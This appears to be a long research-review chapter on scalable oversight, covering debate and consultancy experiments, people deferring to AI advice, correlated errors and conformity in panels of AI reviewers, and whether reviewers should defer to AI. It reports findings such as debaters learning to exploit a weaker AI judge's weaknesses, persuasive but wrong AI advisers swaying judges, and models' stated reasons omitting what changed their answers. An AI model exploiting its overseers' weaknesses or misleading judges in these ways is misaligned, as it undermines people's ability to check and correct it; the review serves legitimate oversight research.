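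Outsiders can stop deferring to the experts only if they can see the material. The Yang–Mills committee at first withheld OpenAI's material while reviewing it, so other physicists had only the committee's word. After criticism, Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held, marking each item as unassessed so that nobody would take its release as an endorsement. Even with the material, running a check can be demanding. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for his own machine. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company had lent him a computer powerful enough to run it.

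## Experiments in which people judge AI arguments

A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but most claims that reviewers judge can't be checked this way. If an AI system knows more about the question than the person judging its answer, deferring to the system doesn't check the answer either, because the judge will repeat the system's mistakes. Its arguments help the judge only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If the system can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one, the judge is equally likely to accept either, so her agreement adds no evidence, however closely she followed the argument.

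Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes for something close to independent persuasion: whenever people rely on a system's answer, a human will have "fully understood why that answer is correct" without deferring much to the system.

### Debate and consultancy

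*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The debaters can take the judge to the step they disagree about, so she doesn't have to check the whole of a long argument. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a class of problems believed to be much larger than the class she could settle by checking one system's answer directly.

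The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether this holds when facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggested measuring a debate format's quality by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for formats that would help non-experts get correct answers from experts.

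*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judge first stated how likely she thought each answer was. Two debaters who had read the story then wrote opening statements for opposite answers, without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns. The judge could ask questions, and the debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. When the judge had heard enough, she ended the session and gave her final probabilities.

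The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser has twice as much space per turn and argues for an answer chosen at random, which is wrong half the time. This is meant to represent a worst case in which an AI system has learned to sound right without being right.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy with a human adviser. Most of the people arguing came from a university debating team. Debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the two methods did equally well. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistakes in human debates to the debater with the right answer missing a useful argument or piece of evidence, and 52% of the mistakes in human consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. More skilled arguers should therefore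 make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan and colleagues used similar questions and found that both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to persuade, compared with 54% without debate. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

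### Can people do better than copying the AI?

Good results can come from deference. Bowman and others (2022) found that people who consulted a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone, and suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), they found that people did best on the exam questions when they sent the chatbot no messages. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one.

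Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Suppose someone knows half the answers, and the chatbot is right on 70% of questions, whether or not she knows the answer. She will score 85% (50% + 35%) with this strategy, without assessing any arguments. But her advantage over the chatbot disappears once it can correctly answer every question she can.

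The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations. The strategy can't explain the gains on the study's other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read. On that task, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants would know the answers to. They gave 192 online participants four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Participants could ask GPT-3.5 whatever they liked, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Each person's four questions included exactly three that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

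Participants were right 55% of the time before using the chatbot and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its original answers. The figures in the extended version by Recchia and colleagues imply that people ended up agreeing with about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. That makes Goldman's right-hand factor about 1.3, so a participant's agreement would raise the probability that the chatbot was right only from 75% to 80%. When participants disagreed with its original answer, that answer was still right nearly 60% of the time. They were worse at catching mistakes than these figures suggest, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they avoided a wrong answer, the chatbot had switched to the right one during the conversation.

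Reading arguments for both sides made people more sceptical. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't read the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### More research, more confidence

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each possible answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also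 received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4. The list may have failed partly because its suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

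Participants' research did not protect them from GPT-4's mistakes. On average, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. One participant who ended up more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

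Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but some of the increase could be reasonable. Failing to find a contradiction is evidence for an answer if wrong answers are easier to contradict than right ones. GPT-4 may also have answered incorrectly on questions where the available evidence is easy to misread, in which case an unbiased researcher would often get them wrong too.

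The best way to separate these explanations is to have people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people did so, in a separate group described in the extended version. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled everyone's scores towards its own, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to establish this.

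Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether any method of oversight beats simply deferring to the AI system. They knew of no published test in which a method using human judges had outperformed consulting a leading AI model that chose its own answer. They stress that they tested only simple methods, so their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

### Claims about COVID-19

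In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge the truth of specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict, then spent three rounds either watching and questioning two GPT-4o debaters or questioning a single GPT-4o consultant, which was assigned the correct side half the time.

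Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancy sessions. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy in consultancy fell further, from 63% to 56%. These judges went from the right verdict to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions. That means they abandoned more than a third of their initially correct verdicts in consultancy and about an eighth in debate. Among sceptics, the two methods did not differ significantly.

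The consultancy sessions show how often judges agreed with a right or wrong adviser.

| Judge's first verdict | Ended up agreeing when the consultant was right | Ended up agreeing when the consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% | 81% |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% | 51% |
| All sessions | 84% | 63% |

The right-hand factor is again about 1.3. Judges who changed their minds had heard three rounds of argument and asked questions, so many were probably persuaded rather than deferring. Yet a consultant who was wrong changed the minds of half the judges who had started with the right answer. In the puzzle experiments by Trouche and colleagues, hardly anyone gave up a right answer so easily, but few people can check whether a consultant has described the research on masks fairly.

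Debate also gave judges a better sense of how reliable their verdicts were. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly informative after debate and misleading after consultancy.

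### People and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study with 507 human decisions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, the AI debaters had no text hidden from the judges, though they probably knew much more about the subjects than the judges did. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic.

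Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 90 judges, the margin of error on their final accuracy is around ten points. The study is therefore better evidence that debate moves people away from false beliefs than that it makes them reliable judges.

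Some judges read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups. Their accuracy was 52% before the debate, 63% after it, and 62% after the discussion. Combining judges' separate verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, produced an accuracy of 65%.

Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues point out that the AI judges probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had less to gain than people who started with false beliefs. The title's contrast between humans and weaker models may therefore reflect what each group already knew as well as how well it judged arguments.

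### When presentation changes the verdict

In another study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether debate protects people from being swayed by how an argument is presented. In the experiment, 369 people each read one AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had changed how one side presented its case but not the evidence in the story. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

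The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), regardless of which side was right. A debater could therefore gain votes without a better case. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only altered versions that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also told the debaters how to argue, so the study doesn't show how often AI systems would adopt such methods by themselves.

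People were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may not be due to speaking order. There were only four stories, with the order fixed in each, and the two in which the accuser of the real culprit spoke first may have been easier. The much larger randomised trial at ICML found no advantage for the first speaker, although its reviewers had already written down their own assessments.

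Participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges to the physical evidence might therefore help, but people who were already better judges may have been more likely to notice it.

### Why the baseline matters

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because researchers choose at random which answer the adviser defends, so the adviser is wrong half the time. A judge who always copies the adviser will score 50%. Choosing at random gives researchers plenty of wrong advice to study and means judges can't infer the right answer from which one the adviser defends. But people rarely consult a system that they know is no better than chance.

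*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right. The judges, which were weaker AI models, were very accurate when the adviser was right but did badly when it was wrong. Debate made them much better at catching wrong answers but did not consistently make them more accurate overall.

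The results from Rahman and colleagues illustrate why. The table estimates how accurate their judges would be with more reliable advisers, assuming the judges responded to right and wrong arguments as they did in the experiment.

| How the judge decides | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 75% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time | Accuracy when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
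| Copies the adviser | 50% | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| Questions the adviser | 61% | 72% | 79% | 37% |
| Hears a debate | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Debate is the best method if the adviser is right half the time and the worst if the adviser is right 90% of the time. Even in the second case it catches the most mistakes, although the estimate of how many is probably too high, because questions a good adviser gets wrong are likely to be hard for debaters and judges too. As with doctors who receive AI advice, the best way to get accurate answers may be a poor way to check the AI. A test of oversight should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, and compare both with the results of simply deferring to the AI.

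*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers but neither adviser responds to the other. Any gain from debate over double consultancy must therefore come from rebuttal. Recchia and colleagues gave half the participants in their first experiment something similar to double consultancy, which may be why those participants were better at catching wrong answers.

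### Is a persuaded judge safer than one who defers?

Deferring to the system means accepting all of its mistakes, but a judge who needs persuading will reject some of them. Persuasion also requires the system to state its reasons, which other people can then examine. Both are good reasons to prefer persuasion, but they are weaker when the system argues much better than the judge can.

If the system becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, someone who decides by its arguments may do worse, while someone who copies its answers will be right as often as before. In the extended version, Recchia and colleagues note that stronger consultants in the experiments by Khan and colleagues won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Engels and others of four oversight games. They found that debate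 succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Training could make this worse if it rewards a system for convincing its judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved the judge's accuracy on mathematics but also learned to exploit its weaknesses. An explanation can also mislead a judge unintentionally. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations made AI judges reject wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often, roughly the same effect as deliberate persuasion.

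Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that AI models were more persuasive on questions of opinion when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. If this also holds for questions of fact, a model's sincerity gives true claims an advantage only when its own view is correct.

A persuaded judge can also mislead the people who rely on her. If she had deferred to the system, she could say so, and others would know that there had been only one assessment. Instead, she will report that she examined the case and agrees. If the system could have persuaded her of the opposite, her agreement adds no more evidence than Ruth's copied vote, but nobody can see this from the record, and she may not know it herself. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong verdict became about 20 points more confident after consultancy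 and 10 after debate.

Persuasion is therefore safer than deference when the judge can check the steps that decide the question, or when an equally capable opponent can show her where to look. When a single, much stronger AI adviser makes a case she can't check, it may be safer for her to defer openly, provided the adviser has a good record on similar questions. If it has no such record, or might have reason to mislead her, she should withhold judgement.

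### Lay judges and known answers

Most judges in these experiments were lay people, and many worked on subjects the researchers had chosen because non-experts would find them difficult. An expert can draw on knowledge that neither the adviser nor the opponent has mentioned. Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias they found may not extend to expert judges, and very experienced radiologists were better than their junior colleagues at rejecting wrong suggestions. But experts may also be overconfident in their ability to spot a bad argument.

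The researchers needed questions with known answers so that they could score the judges. This excluded many of the questions people most need help with, such as whether an untested line of research is promising. It also meant that one of the two answers was always right. In real reviews, both sides may be wrong, and a judge who had to pick a winner would then accept a false claim even if each debater had refuted the other.

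## Panels made up of AI reviewers

An editor can add four AI reviewers to the first at little cost, but agreement among the five may be hardly stronger evidence than one reviewer's verdict. AI reviewers can share mistakes because they learned from the same data or because their developers adapted them from the same base model. They can also defer to one another once they exchange verdicts. Keeping them apart prevents deference but doesn't make their mistakes any less alike, so they can still all be wrong about the same paper.

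### Counting the effective reviewers

If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from averaging, which divides the error variance by the number of scores when the scores are independent. Correlated errors cancel less, and the formula gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise. Five reviewers with *r* = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. A hundred would count as less than 1.7, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*. Here *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, not their scores, since good reviewers' scores should correlate.

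The formula assumes that all reviewers' errors have the same variance, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the panel averages its scores. It is only an approximation for yes-or-no votes. It also can't show how often all the reviewers will be wrong at once. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors, so the formula gives a count of three. All three will be wrong one time in eight if their errors are fully independent, but one time in four if the number of wrong reviewers is always one or three, which still leaves every pair uncorrelated.

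### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error.

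Accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this and found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones still made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared.

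This similarity also affected how models graded each other's work. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the written answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong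 in about 0.02%.

This test treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the shared errors may only reflect a different reading of the words. But the correlation was 0.44 on a second task, choosing the better of two responses, which had fixed right answers. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as between four and six independent ones.

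Newer models also get the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 maths questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would account for much of the gap. If the gap is real, the effective number of independent reviewers makes a panel look safer than it is, because the worst failures are those in which no member dissents.

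Some measured correlations make AI reviewers look less independent than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, which would make three forecasters equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have identical errors whether or not it happened.

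The correlation between two models also depends heavily on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, while correlations among a group of other models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. A designer therefore needs to measure *r* on work similar to what the panel will review.

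### Giving up a right answer

Models that work separately can make the same errors, but they can defer to each other only if they see each other's answers. Most experiments on this deference imitate one that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give a wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about 32% of the time.

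*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that four other models agreed on a different answer. The researchers wrote the other models' answers themselves.

| Questions | Gave up a right answer for the group's wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the group's right one |
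|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 23% | 60% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 55% | 70% |
| Recall of obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 71% | 94% |

On obscure facts, the models adopted most of what the group said, whether it was right or wrong, so they were close to being non-discriminating reflectors. In the experiment by Claidière and colleagues, by contrast, a bare majority had no effect on the puzzle-solvers.

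A model that has guessed correctly has little reason to insist on its answer, so giving way is sometimes reasonable. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when only one other model disagreed, because these are less likely to be guesses. The group of four still overturned 15% of them on broad knowledge questions and 34% on hard science questions. Claims of certainty made the group less persuasive.

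Much of this conformity may not be a response to other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models a line such as "The answer is B" six times, without attributing it to anyone. The line always gave the wrong answer that the model found most plausible. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 57.4% when each line came from a numbered person and 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to check their answer. The cause matters little when counting votes, because a model that repeats whatever its prompt asserts adds no evidence. But because models can conform without a speaker, a wrong verdict could spread through a panel in a shared document or pasted summary, even if no reviewer sees another's name.

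Most of these models are small, and the strongest systems may behave differently. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but hardly at all when the group's answer was far from their own. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. A model that only accepts nearby answers could still end up far from its original view if the other reviewers moved it in small steps.

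### Majorities, experts and group labels

A majority seems to influence models more than a single authority does. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated colleagues. When three colleagues were right and the others each gave a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. This rose to 62.9% when all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer. Giving one colleague a title such as "team leader" added only 5 percentage points in the divided group and 2 in the unanimous one.

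Qu et al. also varied the number of colleagues with titles from one to five. As the number rose, models chose the answer these colleagues endorsed more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. They conclude that models follow authority whether or not it is correct. But the colleagues without titles always gave the opposite answer, so adding titles also enlarged the group giving the endorsed answer from a minority of one to a majority of five. The size of the group could explain much of the increase.

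Other evidence on authority is mixed. In Hu and Qu's experiment, describing all six speakers as a panel of expert professors raised the share of abandoned right answers to 79.4%. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether it came from an executive order or a few people's casual remarks.

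An agent with an impressive title may also prevail by keeping its position. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compare pieces of writing over 12 turns, with one agent playing a member of the public and the other a role such as "expert" or "judge". In one set of conversations where DeepSeek R1 played both parts, the member of the public's rate of agreement with the expert's initial choice rose from 82.5% at the start to 95% at the end. The researchers attribute such shifts mainly to the authoritative agents holding their positions while the others remained flexible. When GPT-4o agents in authority roles took a neutral position, the other agents did not follow them.

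Even meaningless labels can change a model's verdict. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven others that unanimously gave a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.4% when they and the seven others were all in "Group Blue", and 4.2% when the seven were in "Group Green" instead. The lower rate does not reflect good judgement, because a group's colour is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

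### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A model that changes its answer will usually explain why if asked. The explanation may make the change look like independent persuasion, but Hu and Qu report that it rarely mentions the repeated assertion that changed the model's answer. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which a suggested answer influenced a model's written reasoning without appearing in it. Human explanations have the same weakness, as the puzzle-solvers' written justifications showed.

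Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined models' internal activity to see whether a change of answer came with a change in the underlying premise. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona. It answers "Madrid", then three scripted agents say "Rome", and it switches to "Rome". If the agents had persuaded it that the church was in Italy, one might expect it to stop representing Spain. From the model's internal activity, the researchers estimated which words it was poised to produce, and checked whether the original country, or its equivalent in other questions, was among the top 100.

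Among agents that had given in to the group, the original premise appeared more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. The gap was 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B and rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. So the models often stated the group's answer while still representing a premise that supported their own answer.

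Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. The question alone may lead a model to represent Spain, and the models that switched to the group's answer also represented the premise behind it. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the models privately disagreed, but it does show that a changed answer is poor evidence that a model changed its belief. A more direct check is to rerun the same model with an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer and see whether it switches just as readily.

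### Discussion or a plain vote

Designers often let AI agents discuss a question over several rounds, hoping the agents will correct each other. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of the same model and averaged the results over seven sets of questions.

| Model | One agent | Best form of discussion | Majority vote without discussion |
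|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On arithmetic, a vote raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%, while three rounds of discussion in which every agent saw all the others' answers lowered it to 67%. Discussion did slightly better than voting on some other question sets, including professional medicine for Qwen. The gain from voting among identical models shows that some of their errors vary from run to run, but a vote cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

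The researchers explain the results with a mathematical model in which each agent counts its colleagues' answers as evidence. Suppose every agent has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 60% of the answers it sees are right, so counting them leaves its expected confidence in the right answer at 60%. Some agents improve and others get worse, but the average stays the same in every round. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent agents is right 68% of the time.

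This proof assumes that agents respond only to how many agents gave each answer, not to their reasons, so it shows only that mutual deference cannot help on average. If good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones, discussion would raise the average, as it did in the puzzle experiments with people. The test results suggest that these small models gained little this way. In the October 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, a small AI judge also became less accurate after reading debates. More capable models may be better at telling good arguments from bad.

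### What designers have tried

The simplest protection against deference is to collect separate first answers and count them before any exchange, but then no reviewer can correct another. If reviewers do then exchange views, it may help to let each one keep seeing its own first answer. When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one, the share of cases in which it deferred rose from 8% to 89%. A model that keeps its right answers may also keep its wrong ones, which their experiment did not test.

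Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects for six remedies. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these remedies changed the models' behaviour on broad-knowledge questions.

| Remedy | Keeping a right answer against a wrong group | Accepting a right answer from the group |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| An instruction to change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
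| A devil's advocate who gives another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Reasoning step by step first, where the model can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning step by step first, where it must recall the answer | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Most of the remedies made models less likely to change their answers but no better at telling when the group was right. Even telling models to judge the answers on their merits failed, because a model that cannot check an answer cannot tell a right group from a wrong one. Step-by-step reasoning helped in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could use it to check answers itself. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning in smaller models protected right answers against a unanimous wrong group but also made the models less likely to accept corrections.

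Asking AI reviewers to reason first is a remedy for deference, but it can also make their errors more alike. When Kohli asked the nine judges to do this, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The usual remedy for shared mistakes is to choose models from different families, in the hope of getting the varied skills that critical triangulation requires. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two reviewers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both will accept a false claim with probability

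p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two AI reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired 15 open-weight models across families instead of within them. They used simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Kohli's panel gained nothing from keeping only the best judge from each family, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Chen, however, found that a varied group of models beat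 repeated runs of a single model when the models were equally good. Variety is therefore worth having, but not if it requires using much weaker reviewers.

A designer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the false one. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so two consistent reviewers can pass it and still share many errors.

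Passing on reasons without verdicts would target deference most directly, but it seems to be untested in AI panels. In the closest experiment, Hussain and Nielbo had the group giving wrong answers add a one-line reason. Models gave up only slightly more of their right answers, 24.9% instead of 22.8% on broad knowledge and 74.2% instead of 71.0% on obscure facts, so most of the effect came from the bare verdict. Because the group was always wrong and still stated its answer, the comparison can't show whether reasons help models recognise when their colleagues are right. A proper test would give an AI reviewer a colleague's observations about a paper without the verdict, and compare its responses when the colleague is right and when the colleague is wrong. Removing the verdict may not be enough, since a list of five serious flaws makes the colleague's vote obvious.

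## Whether AI overseers should be designed to keep reviewers independent

People who build a reviewing system choose when reviewers see an AI's verdict, whether they also see its reasons, and who hears about a disagreement. The right choices depend partly on how a reviewer should respond to an AI that is better at the task than she is. She could let its verdict replace her own reasons or treat it as one reason among others.

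### Replacing the reviewer's reasons

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange calls the first response AI preemptionism. It extends to machines a view that Zagzebski and others have defended about human authorities. If an AI system has proved more reliable than a radiologist at reading scans, a preemptionist would tell her to adopt its reading and give her own impression no weight.

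The argument for this is that any compromise lowers accuracy. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no claims, a reviewer judging alone is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of claims, with the AI right on 19% and the reviewer right on 4%. If she always copies the AI, she will be right 95% of the time. If she instead overrules it in a quarter of their disagreements, at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, her accuracy will fall to about 91%.

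The AI is right in 19 disagreements for every 4 in which she is, so to do better than copying it, she would need to be almost five times as likely to hold out when she is right as when she is wrong. People don't seem to be that selective. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started out disagreeing with an AI consultant were only about twice as likely to hold out when it was wrong as when it was right.

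Even a very reliable system can overlook something the reviewer knows. Lange argues that people are especially likely to forget this about an AI, because its good record and hidden workings encourage them to assume it has already considered their reasons. A preemptionist can reply that the record already reflects such oversights. If the AI is right 95% of the time despite them, a reviewer who overrules it whenever she suspects one will probably do worse. This reply fails when she has specific information that the AI lacked, such as an operation missing from the patient's file, because the AI's record comes from cases unlike this one.

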